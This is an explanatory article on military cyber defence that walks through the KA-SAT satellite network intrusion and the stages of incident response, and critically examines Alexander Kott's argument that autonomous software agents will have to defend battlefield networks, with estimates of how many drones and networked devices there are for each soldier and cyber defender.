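# Autonomous cyber defence on a battlefield where machines outnumber soldiers

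## Military cyber defence and the agents involved in it

Military cyber defence is the protection of an armed force's computers, networks and data from people who break in to spy, steal or sabotage. These computers include those in offices and data centres, as well as those in radios, drones, vehicles and the tablets officers use to plan attacks. The people who do this work, called cyber defenders, already rely on software for much of it. Since the 2010s, military researchers have argued that software must also make many of the decisions.

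The US Department of Defense (DOD) distinguishes defensive from offensive cyber operations by their purpose, according to *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Offensive operations project power into other people's networks, for instance by breaking into an adversary system of military value. Defensive operations counter an active or imminent threat to friendly networks, for instance by closing the router ports that an intruder is using. Routine work such as configuring and maintaining networks is a separate category because it guards against threats in general. Defensive operations can extend beyond friendly computers, such as in GAO's example of outside countermeasures against a botnet, a large group of computers linked by malware.

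### One intrusion from start to finish

Armed forces seldom publish a full account of a break-in, but Viasat published one of the attack on KA-SAT, its commercial satellite internet network. The network's users included Ukrainian military and police units, according to The Stack's *Viasat attack caused by misconfigured VPN*. The attack came on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine.

First access, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), came through a VPN appliance, a device that lets staff reach a private network from outside. It had a configuration error, which Viasat did not describe, and the attacker used the error to enter the network's management segment. Next came the spread, which defenders call lateral movement: the attacker went from that foothold to the systems that operate the network. Then came the effect. The attacker sent management commands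 to a large number of home modems at once, and the commands overwrote key data in their memory, so that they could no longer connect. Tens of thousands dropped off the network, including most of those that had been active in Ukraine. Viasat called the commands legitimate, meaning that they were of a kind its own operators could have sent, and this makes such a step hard to tell from ordinary administration. (The summary of a later conference talk, DEF CON's *Defending KA-SAT*, also mentions malware on the modems.)

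Viasat's staff saw the last stage of the intrusion first and had to work backwards. At about 03:02 UTC they noticed a flood of malicious traffic from modems inside Ukraine, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. They worked with colleagues from Skylogic, which ran this part of the network, to force the offending modems off, but for several hours others took their place. Meanwhile, modems were dropping off the network, slowly at first and then, from about 04:15, in large numbers across Europe. Only later forensic work uncovered the VPN error and the movement through the management network.

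It is hard to tell how much this hurt Ukrainian forces. Viasat wrote that the attack hit a consumer part of the network and did not affect the government users Viasat served directly.

### What the defender does at each stage

A defender tries to break such a chain as early as possible, by going round a cycle: collect data, detect, investigate, contain, restore.

Defenders have to start collecting data before anything goes wrong, because they can't record a computer's activity after the fact. The standard tool is endpoint detection and response (EDR), a small program on each laptop or server (the "endpoint") that records which programs start, which files they change and which addresses they contact, and sends the record to a central server. It can also carry out commands from that server, such as stopping a program or cutting the computer off from everything except the defender's console.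 Other sensors monitor the traffic between computers. The US Army pools data for its defenders in a platform named Gabriel Nimbus. An officer who works on it said in a U.S. Army article that the difficulty was making sense of so much data fast enough. The Army has since added AI tools that let soldiers ask questions about the data in plain language. The article gives no measurements of how well they work.

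Detection means finding signs of an intruder in that record, such as a file that matches known malware or a clerk's computer that starts trying passwords on a server at night. An EDR tool checks for such patterns and raises an alert. Intruders can still go unnoticed for a long time. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Pentagon personnel breach — undetected for months — renews cyber standard scrutiny* that unauthorised users had access to sensitive Pentagon personnel records for roughly nine months before anyone discovered the breach.

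An alert is only a suspicion, so somebody has to investigate. The investigator pulls more data to decide whether the alert is a false positive, meaning that harmless activity raised it. If it is not, the investigator works out how the intruder got in and which other machines they reached. Investigators can make the more harmful mistake of dismissing a real intrusion. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed* that the people handling an alert on a civilian network of the Department of Homeland Security did this twice before the department confirmed the breach. In the KA-SAT case, investigators established within 36 hours that something had overwritten the modems' memory in a distinctive pattern.

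To contain an intrusion, the defender disconnects a computer, disables an account or blocks an address. Each of these steps also disrupts normal work, since a disconnected computer can no longer do its job. Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026), whose *COHORT* system devises and tests countermeasures, rule out deploying any control that breaks legitimate services, even if it disrupts the attack.

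Restoration returns machines to a state the defender can trust, usually by wiping them and reinstalling their software, and closes the hole the intruder used. A factory reset could revive the KA-SAT modems, but Viasat still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was quicker for many customers. The network was fully stable within several days, but attacks continued for many weeks, so the defenders were restoring service while fending off new attempts.

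### Who does this work in the US forces

US Cyber Command, the combatant command for cyberspace, defends the Department of Defense's (DOD's) networks and supports other commanders with cyber operations. Army Cyber Command supplies its Army forces, and the other services have their own counterparts (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer* on Cyber Command, 2025). Most day-to-day protection, however, falls to signal and communications units and to 23 organisations that DOD calls cybersecurity service providers.

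GAO counted 60,763 military and civilian personnel, plus 9,501 contractors, in units that conduct cyberspace operations. The total is a poor measure of how many people pursue intruders, because about 20,000 of those counted serve in Air Force communications squadrons, whose job is to run and secure networks.

Cyber Protection Teams specialise in pursuing intruders. They belong to the Cyber Mission Force, Cyber Command's operational arm, which has 133 teams of several types according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on cyberspace operations. The head of Army Cyber Command told reporters in 2017 that the protection teams differ from a network's own administrators because "they hunt for adversaries". C4ISRNet's *A peek inside Army cyber protection teams* (2017) described an Army team as a headquarters section, two mission elements and a support element, with matching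 people and equipment so that elements could deploy separately.

A Cyber Protection Team usually works on somebody else's network. It hunts for intruders and removes them, helps the owner to harden the network, and assesses its security. Preparing for this work takes time. In *Optimizing Cyber Protection Team (CPT) Operations*, Wleklinski, Logan and colleagues analysed the process that Cyber Command set out in 2020. It starts with a trigger, such as threat intelligence or a detected intrusion. Planners then set objectives, map the network and identify its critical parts, allocate forces and issue orders. The team gains access and does its work only after these steps, and an assessment follows.

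The researchers counted 126 tasks and calculated that a mission would take 28 days at best. They did not time real missions, but assumed that everyone was available, nobody had to redo anything and each task took a day or two. Although they describe the process as linear, many tasks must overlap in their chart, since 126 one-day tasks do not fit end to end into 28 days. They expect real missions to take much longer, which seems likely for teams that follow the manual. They leave the question of how strictly teams follow it to later research.

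Some teams now train with AI tools. *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026) describes an exercise in which soldiers defended systems for deployment planning, aviation, logistics and medical care. They used Google's Gemini to organise data and speed up planning, and checked everything it produced. Army Cyber Command's Task Force Lexington has since gone further and "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team composed of software agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). The task force trains the agents in an isolated test environment, then gradually gives them access to the Army's network under human oversight.

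### Headquarters networks and tactical networks

A headquarters network runs in buildings and data centres with steady power and fast links. Defenders can collect a lot of data from it and do much of their work from another continent. Before the war with Iran, the Army's network command moved digital services between theatres for the first time, so that staff in the Middle East could concentrate on the crisis while others ran the network (Lawrence, 2026, *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters*).

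Such networks also put many valuable things in one place. In November 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported a breach that could jeopardise a "vast swathe" of tactical, personnel and logistics data. Inquisitr's summary of the report, *Hackers breach US Air Force's Cloud One platform, Reuters reports* (2026), cited an anonymous source who said the intruders had reached the control plane, from which administrators manage the platform. If so, they targeted the same kind of system as the KA-SAT attacker. The damage may have been limited, since an Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek, *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026), reported no effect on mission-critical or classified systems.

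A tactical network consists of the radios, computers and links that units in or near combat use, often with weak or broken connections. Units set it up in the field as an extension of existing networks, so an intruder on one may be able to get into the other. The enemy can also capture a device. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, reported that Russian military intelligence had captured Ukrainian tablets on the battlefield and tried to use them to enter the armed forces' combat data system. Soldiers used these tablets to plan and carry out missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says it thwarted attempt to breach military tablets*.

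The operation had the same stages as the one against KA-SAT but used different means. The attackers first gained access by capturing tablets. They could then use access settings already on the tablets to send malicious files to other Android devices, as Computer Weekly explained. The malware was intended for espionage and could scan files, monitor traffic and periodically steal sensitive information, according to a joint notice by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners (2023). The SBU said it had stopped the operation in the planning phase. However, the CISA notice describes the malware as already used in a campaign against Ukrainian military devices, so some devices may have been infected before the SBU intervened.

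The question of where to place a tactical network's defenders is an old one. Pomerleau (2018) reported in *Is it better to defend the Army's network in the field* that a US Army pilot programme placed cyber specialists with combat brigades and also tried defending their networks from a distance. Remote defence needs a working link to carry data out and commands back.

### Robots, software agents and autonomy

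An agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out toward a goal. A robot is an agent with a body, such as a drone or an uncrewed ground vehicle. A software agent is a program that runs on computers and acts through networks. A cyber defence agent is a software agent that detects intrusions and acts against them on friendly computers. A software agent can run on a robot, as when a cyber defence agent runs on a drone's flight computer to protect it.

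Many people now use "agent" only for systems built on large language models, as Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, but the word has been common in AI research since the mid-1990s. Programs that defend computers without human help also predate these systems. At a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, programs found and repaired software flaws without human supervision, though only in file formats and for types of flaw that the contest had fixed in advance.

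An automated system carries out a response that a person worked out beforehand, whereas an autonomous system selects its own response from what it observes and the goal it has. Much existing security software is automated and runs "playbooks", or prepared lists of steps for known attack patterns. A playbook might lock any account after ten wrong passwords, whether a spy or the account's owner entered them. A more autonomous program could base its response on where the attempts come from and what the account is for. The difference is one of degree, and it is separate from whether the software needs permission to act. A crude script may run unsupervised, while a sophisticated agent may need a person to approve every step.

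### Four ways to build a defending agent

Frydman and colleagues distinguish four types of defending agent. Suppose malware infects a laptop in a brigade headquarters and starts trying passwords on the file server.

A scripted agent follows fixed instructions. Whenever the EDR tool raises an alert for password guessing, the script disconnects the laptop and notifies a defender. This makes the agent predictable, but it will disconnect the laptop even if that laptop holds the only copy of tomorrow's movement plan.

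A planner works from a model of the network that records which computers exist, what state each is in, and what each action would change. It searches for a sequence of steps that would clean the network while keeping the movement plan available, perhaps blocking the laptop's route to the server, copying the plan to a clean machine, and then wiping the laptop. If the model omits a second infected laptop, the planner's steps won't include cleaning it.

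Reinforcement learning trains an agent in a simulator, where it faces thousands of mock intrusions and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises its expected total score. If the agent loses one point for each minute a laptop is infected and five points for disconnecting it, it will learn to disconnect the laptop whenever it expects to lose more than five points by leaving it connected. Dotterrer and colleagues write that such agents choose containment steps quickly but struggle on unfamiliar networks, and that people find it hard to understand their choices.

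A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained on vast amounts of text before it is used to defend a network. It can read the alert and the laptop's logs, infer from a file name that the laptop holds the movement plan, and write commands to contain the infection and an explanation for the defender. It can also report threats that don't exist or miss real ones.

Developers combine these types and split the work among several agents. In COHORT, one language-model agent suggests a countermeasure, another turns it into commands for real firewalls and routers, and a third looks for mistakes. A scripted attacker then repeats the original attack on an emulated copy of the network, while a separate test checks that ordinary traffic still gets through. People still handle deployment to a live network.

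## The argument that human defenders will not be enough

Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, set out the case for autonomous cyber defence in a short paper of December 2018, *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*. Kott (2018) wrote that reliance on human cyber defenders would become "untenable" and that software agents would probably become the main cyber fighters.

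The paper describes ground combat in roughly 2035 to 2050, when Kott expected seven main types of "intelligent things" to be in use. Three are robots: vehicles that carry soldiers and supplies over rough ground, munitions that steer themselves to targets, and drones or ground robots that collect information. The other four are software agents: one interprets the information, one draws up and monitors battle plans, one manages the network, and the last is the cyber defence agent.

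Kott ranked the cyber defence agent above the others on his list because they all run on computers that an enemy can attack. Kott argued that they can't survive without its protection, whereas none of them can directly help it survive. The last claim is too strong. A cyber defence agent on a vehicle is lost if a missile destroys the vehicle, so it depends on the defensive munitions on Kott's list. Kott's network management agent would also detect anomalies and adapt to hostile actions, which is close to cyber defence. A more modest reason for the ranking still holds, which is that the more robots an army fields, the more an enemy gains from a successful attack on their software.

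### The six premises

Kott gave the reasons for the main conclusion in a single long sentence. Separated, they are:

1. The force will have a very large number of agents that an enemy can target.
2. The network will be complex and diverse. Devices will come from many makers, and a brigade in a city will also have to deal with enemy and civilian devices, perhaps a million per square kilometre in all.
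3. A battle fought largely by robots will have a fast tempo.
4. The enemy will interfere with communications, which makes it difficult to defend devices from a central site.
5. Soldiers will be few, and spread over a wide area.
6. Those soldiers will already have a high cognitive load from tasks other than cyber defence.

Kott wrote that these factors together make an intelligent, autonomous cyber defence agent "a necessity". The agent would plan and act without waiting for approval, but a person could observe and redirect it whenever a communications link allowed.

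The argument also rests on the assumption that a capable enemy's malware will sometimes get in. If armies could keep all malware out, nobody would need to fight it on the robots themselves.

### How the idea developed

The argument starts from *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (Scharre, 2014), which forecast that swarms of cooperating robots could bring greater mass, coordination and speed to the battlefield, and that the technology would be widely available. Kott later cited it to support the claim that intelligent agents will make up a growing share of military assets.

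In March 2015, a US Army-sponsored workshop on ground combat in 2050 concluded that robots would outnumber humans, according to The Diplomat's *Super Humans and Killer Robots* (2015). The workshop's report, *Visualizing the Tactical Ground Battlefield in the Year 2050* (Kott, Alberts and colleagues, 2015), treated managing these robots as a critical challenge and listed protecting networks among their missions.

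A second meeting that November led Kott, Swami and West to write *The Internet of Battle Things* (2016), which contains several of the later premises. They expected enormous numbers of varied devices, an enemy hidden inside the network, and human attention as the tightest limit on the system. But they asked for near-complete autonomy only in managing communications, to spare soldiers the work. Against intruders they proposed several measures, including anomaly detection, decoys and discarding suspect devices.

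The autonomous defender became prominent with a NATO research group, IST-152, which began work in September 2016 with Kott as its chair. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of the group's October 2017 workshop in Prague, emphasised that agents should react far faster than people can, before malware does major damage or destroys the agents themselves. In March 2018, Kott (2018) added the argument from scarcity, writing in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* that human cyber experts "will be always scarce on the battlefield".

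Kott wrote or co-wrote all of these documents after Scharre's, so their agreement shows how one circle of researchers developed the idea and should not count as independent support for it.

### What each premise contributes

Kott did not explain how the six premises fit together, and they play quite different roles in the argument. Suppose a supply robot is driving towards the front when malware gets into its navigation computer. A cyber defender at a distant base, a soldier nearby, or software on the robot might remove it. If the enemy is jamming the radio link, the defender at the base can neither see the problem nor send a command. If the nearest soldiers are two kilometres away, or are trying to survive, they can't help either, and only the software is left to do it.

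The argument rules out each possible human defender in turn, so it needs several premises to hold at once. Jamming rules out only a remote defender. The shortage of soldiers, or their workload, rules out only a defender nearby, and it hardly matters while the link works, because someone at the base can then do the job. Kott makes much the same argument for a single vehicle and adds that soldiers with direct access to it would probably lack the skills as well as the time.

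Tempo is the only premise that could rule out human defenders on its own. If malware does its damage within seconds, people are too slow to stop it, regardless of their number or location. But Kott's premise is about the tempo of the battle, and a fast battle does not mean that every intrusion needs a response within seconds. If malware spends a week quietly copying maps, a person has plenty of time to intervene. The Prague version is more relevant because it compares human reactions with the speed of the malware.

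The number of machines is, by itself, the weakest reason to think human defenders will not be enough. Suppose a brigade has 10,000 devices, and each day one in a hundred raises an alert that takes an hour to investigate. That makes 100 hours of work a day, or ten defenders on ten-hour shifts. With 100,000 devices, the brigade would need a hundred defenders. That would be expensive, but it would be impossible only if the army couldn't find, train or transport that many people, so the argument also has to show that defenders are scarce.

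Even where no person can respond, a simple script might. A script on the supply robot could reinstall the navigation software from a clean copy whenever the software changes unexpectedly. That would be automated defence, whereas Kott wants autonomous defence. The case for autonomy therefore depends on the premise about complexity. A script won't be enough if devices vary so much, and malware changes so quickly, that nobody can write suitable responses in advance.

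No single premise therefore establishes Kott's conclusion. One argument for it combines complexity with tempo. Another combines complexity with jamming and with soldiers who are absent or overloaded, but it applies only to devices that have lost their link, and only while the link is down.

### The alternatives the argument has to exclude

Kott calls autonomous cyber defence a necessity, which implies that no alternative would be enough, but the paper only briefly discusses what else an army could try.

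The argument assumes a force that is already full of networked robots. Kott argues that future battlefields will be so lethal, and forces so dispersed, that armies will have to use robotic vehicles widely. Scharre (2015), in *Counter-Swarm*, adds that cheap drones are spreading, so an army that holds back from using them will face them anyway. These are reasons to own many robots, but they don't show that every robot needs a radio link and a complicated computer. An army could reduce its exposure to cyber attack by leaving these out where it can.

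An army could also treat devices as expendable, discarding or disconnecting any that it believes the enemy has compromised. Kott and colleagues called this "disposable" security in 2016. Large numbers help the defender here, because a force with thousands of sensors can do without fifty, though it can't so easily abandon a vehicle carrying a platoon's ammunition. Someone or something must also decide which devices to discard, and an enemy who can make healthy devices look infected could trick the army into discarding them.

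CNAS's *Beyond Killer Robots* (2018) expected AI to improve security through better knowledge of what is on a network and fewer flaws in source code. Engineers can do much of this work before a battle, when they have time, electricity and working communications links. It would weaken Kott's assumption that malware gets in, but probably not remove it. Better source code would not necessarily have stopped the KA-SAT intruder, who used a configuration error, or the Russian operation that began with captured tablets.

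An army could train more people or divide the work differently. In War on the Rocks' *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre suggests that when a swarm is too much for one person, one controller could monitor the vehicles' health while another sets goals and a third approves risky actions. A cyber defender could join such a team. These changes would ease the problems of numbers and workload, but they would not help against malware that works in seconds, and jamming could still cut defenders off from the robots unless they travelled together. Kott treats the scarcity of people as a given and does not compare the cost of more defenders with that of developing agents. In a later interview, AFCEA's *Army Gears Up To Battle for Cyber Resilience*, he described reliance on human defenders as economically and technically inefficient. That claim is weaker than "untenable" and perhaps easier to defend.

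Powerful software at a headquarters can help a small staff protect many devices. The US Army is already doing this. According to DVIDS's *Speed as a Weapon*, a new AI tool on the Army's Gabriel Nimbus data platform enables "one analyst to act as many". Kott objects that central automation needs a link, and said in the AFCEA interview that a sophisticated attacker begins by cutting defenders off from the devices they protect. Kott also wrote that commercial EDR products will probably keep relying on a central server, so their makers will prefer to limit what the program on the device can do alone.

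This objection applies well to a drone under jamming but poorly to a headquarters network with cables and steady power. A middle option, which Kott wanted in the same interview, is to install smarter versions of the central response tools locally on parts of the network. A server in a brigade's command vehicle might still reach robots that have lost contact with a base on another continent.

The one case the alternatives do not cover is a device that is too valuable to discard, has no link to a defender, and carries malware that will do its damage before the link returns. Kott's paper does not answer the empirical question of how much of military cyber defence this case represents.

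### From "people cannot" to "machines can"

The failure of every alternative would not mean that software will succeed. In February 2018 Kott told an industry conference that "the AI we have now is not smart enough" to fight cyberattacks, as Tressel (2018) reported in *ARL chief scientist*. According to the December paper, an agent that could operate intelligently on a real battlefield was beyond the AI of the day.

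The agent would be hard to build, partly because it would have to adapt to new enemy tactics from a handful of examples, most of them unlabelled and some planted by the enemy to mislead it. Hardware was the other difficulty. Successful AI systems drew on large computers and plenty of electricity, while a battlefield agent has to run on a small, low-power processor. It can't send its calculations to a data centre either, because the enemy is jamming the link, which is also why Kott argues the agent is necessary.

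Kott nevertheless concluded that "by necessity" such agents were likely to become the main cyber fighters. But needing them is not enough to make them likely, because an army can need something that nobody knows how to make. It would then have to reconsider the alternatives, perhaps by fielding fewer robots. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, still placed the task "far beyond" the AI of the time, though they pointed to research on learning from few examples as a way forward. These judgements are now old, so what machines can do has to be judged from tests of current systems.

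The agent may not need to be as good as a skilled defender, because a robot without a link often has no other defence. Kott asks commanders to weigh the agent's mistakes against the death or destruction that could follow if it did nothing. Some mistakes are worse than doing nothing, such as deleting software that a healthy vehicle needs. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *L* the loss that the agent prevents by acting on a real intrusion, and *H* the harm that its action does to the friendly computer. Acting is better than waiting when *p* × *L* is greater than *H*.

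False positives make this condition harder to meet. A December 2018 article in Federal Times cited a study by the research firm Ponemon, in which organisations received about 17,000 malware alerts a week and considered only 19% of them reliable. If "reliable" means "real", an agent that acted on every alert would do more good than harm only if *L* were more than about five times *H*. Quarantining one suspicious file might meet that condition, but shutting down a vehicle's engine controller might not. The study could also support Kott's argument, because the organisations investigated only 4% of the alerts, which suggests that people were not coping.

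### The sceptics of the time

The Federal Times article contrasted Kott's view with that of unnamed experts who feared that AI would bring "false security", because its behaviour is hard to perfect. It also discussed a second paper from the same issue of the Army's *Cyber Defense Review*, *AI in Cyberspace*, by Maymí and Lathrop. They wanted to combine AI that follows pre-programmed logic, such as decision trees, with AI that learns to spot anomalies, because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Their advice concerns how to build a defender and doesn't settle how much it should do without permission, so it is not a rebuttal of Kott. Both worked for Soar Technology, which had used this combination in a Navy project, and Maymí had co-written the 2015 workshop report with Kott.

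More pointed doubts came from inside the NATO group. In the Prague report, Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar expected autonomous agents to introduce "whole new classes of errors" into critical systems, whose operators have procedures designed to limit human error. They also thought it debatable whether agents would be worth the extra training, new procedures and certification in systems that have unreliable links but need a stable connection to decide quickly, or that must be right under all conditions.

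Scharre, whose forecast Kott relied on, saw a security benefit in keeping people involved. An enemy who breaks into a highly autonomous swarm might turn it on friendly forces with a few lines of code. If some functions require a person's authorisation, the enemy has to fake that as well, so the person acts as a "human firewall". The same reasoning applies to a cyber defence agent, which would be a tempting target because it has permission to delete software. Scharre recommended a mixture of human and machine decisions, since robots that needed approval for everything would be of little use when communications failed.

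The NATO group's final position was close to this. In the summary of *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) repeat that reliance on human defenders will be untenable and that agents will be necessary. In the introduction, however, they call agents "one form" of effective response. They describe agents that add to the limited capacity of human defenders and work under human control when ordered to and when conditions permit.

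## How many machines there are for each human

Kott's first premise is that a future force will contain very many machines that an enemy could attack. Whether machines will outnumber people depends on which machines and which people one counts. Robots may outnumber soldiers, networked devices may outnumber cyber defenders, and software agents may outnumber their operators. Only the ratio of networked devices to cyber defenders is directly relevant to Kott's conclusion, but most published figures are about robots.

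### Robots and soldiers

President Zelensky says Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, July 2026). In January 2025 he put the army at 880,000 people, so the country makes about eleven drones a year for each soldier. Soldiers don't necessarily have that many each, because many of the drones are flying bombs that explode on their first successful flight, and jamming and gunfire bring down many others.

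The number of drones in service is roughly the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days each one lasts. Ten million a year is about 27,400 a day. If a drone lasts ten days on average, including its time in a crate, the army has some 274,000, or one for every three soldiers. Drones outnumber soldiers only if they last more than about 32 days on average. Without a reliable figure for how long they last, it's hard to tell whether Ukraine has passed that point.

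Purchase figures can also be mistaken for production figures. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) drew on a ministry statement about procurement. The ministry's purchasing agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. Deliveries therefore rose by almost 270%, not 370%, and production may have grown more slowly if the ministry now buys drones that units or charities used to buy.

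Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in January that Russia planned to make 1,000 drones a day (Литвин, 2026, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*). UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* reports a rate of 2,000 jet-powered attack drones a month and a stockpile of about 10,000 piston-engine ones. Syrskyi has also put the Russian force in Ukraine at 721,300 people (РБК-Україна, *Сирський розкрив, скільки солдатів РФ кинула в наступ в Україні*). That is about one stockpiled drone for every 72 soldiers, not counting small front-line drones, which are probably far more numerous.

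Ground robots are much rarer. Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 in the first seven months of 2026 (UNITED24 Media, *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*), almost double the total for 2025 (Delo.ua, *Закупівлі зросли майже вдвічі*). Far fewer seem to be at work on a given day. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) gives monthly counts of supply and evacuation missions from DELTA, the armed forces' combat data system. These rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August, or about 810 a day. If a working robot makes one trip every three days, about 2,400 robots could carry out all these missions, or roughly one for every 360 soldiers. Combat missions would add little. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that they make up only 2% of ground-robot tasks in one brigade that uses the machines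 heavily.

Losses explain part of the gap between robots ordered and robots at work. Bidochko describes the rescue of a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots before the seventh brought him back.

Counts of these losses are unreliable. In September, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) reported that over 3,000 Russian ground robots had been hit that year, including more than 500 in August. By late November the claimed total had passed 4,000, but Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, pointed out that the General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. The two totals can't measure the same thing. Perhaps the larger one includes damaged robots, or several hits on one robot.

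The United States has the most ambitious plans but the least wartime experience. The Pentagon wants to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions and is asking Congress for about $50 billion on top of its regular budget request, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. If all of that money went to buying two million weapons, they would cost an average of $25,000 each, so most would have to be fairly simple. They would also outnumber the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty. Defense News' *Recap* (2026) of an Army conference reports that the Pentagon has announced a four-star command for unmanned and autonomous warfare, and that the Army is setting up one of its own. Russia is also expanding its Unmanned Systems Forces, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026).

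### Networked devices and cyber defenders

The 133 teams of the US Cyber Mission Force have about 6,200 people, many of whom work on attack or intelligence. In the force's original design, 68 of the teams were Cyber Protection Teams with 39 members each, or about 2,650 people. If the Pentagon added a million networked robots, there would be about 380 for each member of a protection team and 160 for each member of the Cyber Mission Force. There would be only 14 for each of the roughly 70,000 people GAO counted in units that conduct cyberspace operations.

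The ratio therefore varies by a factor of more than 25 depending on who counts as a cyber defender. It also depends on what counts as a device. A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable gives an intruder no radio link to attack, and a drone in a warehouse needs little attention until somebody switches it on. But these ratios also leave out the laptops, servers and radios that the same people already protect.

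De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019) argue in *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* that connected devices will multiply much faster than the experts available to protect them. They cite an estimate that the world had 2 billion connected devices in 2006 and 15 billion in 2015, with a forecast of 200 billion for 2020. The forecast was far too high, since later estimates for 2020 are in the low tens of billions at most. Their general point still holds, because a factory can build a drone far faster than an army can train a cyber defender. But the figures describe civilian devices, so they can't be used to work out how many machines a military force will have for each human.

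Kott expected a future brigade to have several orders of magnitude more connected devices than one in 2018, and forecast a million devices per square kilometre. Ukraine is far below that density. If all 10 million drones from a year's production were in service at once, along a front 1,200 kilometres long and 20 kilometres deep, there would be about 420 per square kilometre. Kott's figure is 2,400 times higher.

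The comparison is a little unfair, because Kott's million includes civilian and enemy devices. In a district with 20,000 residents per square kilometre, reaching a million would take 50 devices per resident, which is a lot but perhaps not absurd for 2050. The civilian and enemy devices would make detection harder, because a brigade's cyber defenders would have to pick out hostile signals among them and an enemy could hide in them. But the defenders would not have to protect or patch them.

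### Software agents and operators

The ratio of software agents to operators is the easiest to increase and the hardest to interpret. De Lucia and colleagues expect a robot to carry one or several software agents. If each of 2,000 robots carries three, the army has 6,000 software agents. If developers then split each agent's job between two agents, the army would have 12,000 but no more machines to protect.

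Armed forces have published little about how many software agents they run. The US Army has a design for a Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, but the team's size does not show how many such teams one person could oversee. That depends on cognitive load, specifically how often the agents need a person to make a decision.

The war in Ukraine also shows that a large stock of machines does not necessarily mean that each operator runs many at once. A small attack drone typically needs a pilot for the whole flight, so a unit with ten pilots and a thousand drones flies about ten at a time. Drones with more autonomy would remove this limit, and the number switched on and connected at once could then grow much faster than the stock.

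### Identical machines and different machines

Protecting a thousand identical drones takes a cyber defender much less work than protecting a thousand different ones. Identical drones have the same flaws, so a single patch (a software update that removes a flaw) works on all of them, and a rule for detecting malware on one works on the rest. But an enemy who finds a flaw can use it against every drone.

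Suppose that an enemy who studies a drone model's software has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw, and that the models have nothing in common. The figures below compare three fleets of 1,000 drones.

| | One model | 20 models, 50 drones each | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones exposed if the enemy studies one model | 100 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Average number exposed if the enemy studies every model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
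| Chance that at least one drone is exposed if the enemy studies every model | 10% | 88% | almost 100% |
| Chance that more than half are exposed if the enemy studies every model | 10% | below one in a million | practically zero |
| Patches needed to fix one flaw in each model | 1 | 20 | 1,000 |

Which fleet is safer depends on what the enemy wants. If the enemy wants to ground the whole fleet on the morning of an offensive, variety is an excellent defence. If the enemy needs to compromise only one drone, for instance to get into the network behind it, variety makes the job easier, as long as the enemy has the resources to study many models. Variety also means that defenders have to write and test more patches.

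The number of machines per defender is therefore a poor guide to workload. A team that looks after 100,000 drones of one model may have less to do than a team that looks after 2,000 drones of 40 models. This is another reason Kott's argument has to include complexity as well as numbers.

Fleets are usually less varied than a list of models suggests, since drones from different makers may contain the same radio chip or flight software. In August 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry began to buy ground robots to common specifications, and no maker may supply more than half of any class, according to *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications* (Mukhina, 2026). A flaw in one maker's own software should therefore affect no more than half of a class. But the rules allow different makers to use the same controller, and if all the makers in a class do so, a flaw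 in that controller could affect the whole class.

An army that loses many drones replaces its fleet quickly. If drones last 30 days on average, and the enemy destroys old and new ones at the same rate, only about 14% of today's fleet will be left in 60 days. An army that fixes a flaw at the factory can therefore replace most of its vulnerable drones without patching them in the field, and an intruder who has taken over a drone soon loses it. But fast replacement also helps an enemy who gets into the factory or the update server, because the army will distribute the malware itself.

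### Known compromises of battlefield machines

In the best-attested case, reported by the Wall Street Journal in December 2009, militants in Iraq recorded live video from US Predator drones using programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost $26. They didn't have to break into any system, because the drones sent the video without encryption and anyone with a suitable receiver could watch it. US forces discovered this when they captured a militant whose laptop contained the recordings, and they later found more on other laptops. Officials told the newspaper that there was no evidence of anyone taking control of a drone. The militants could, however, see which places the Americans were watching.

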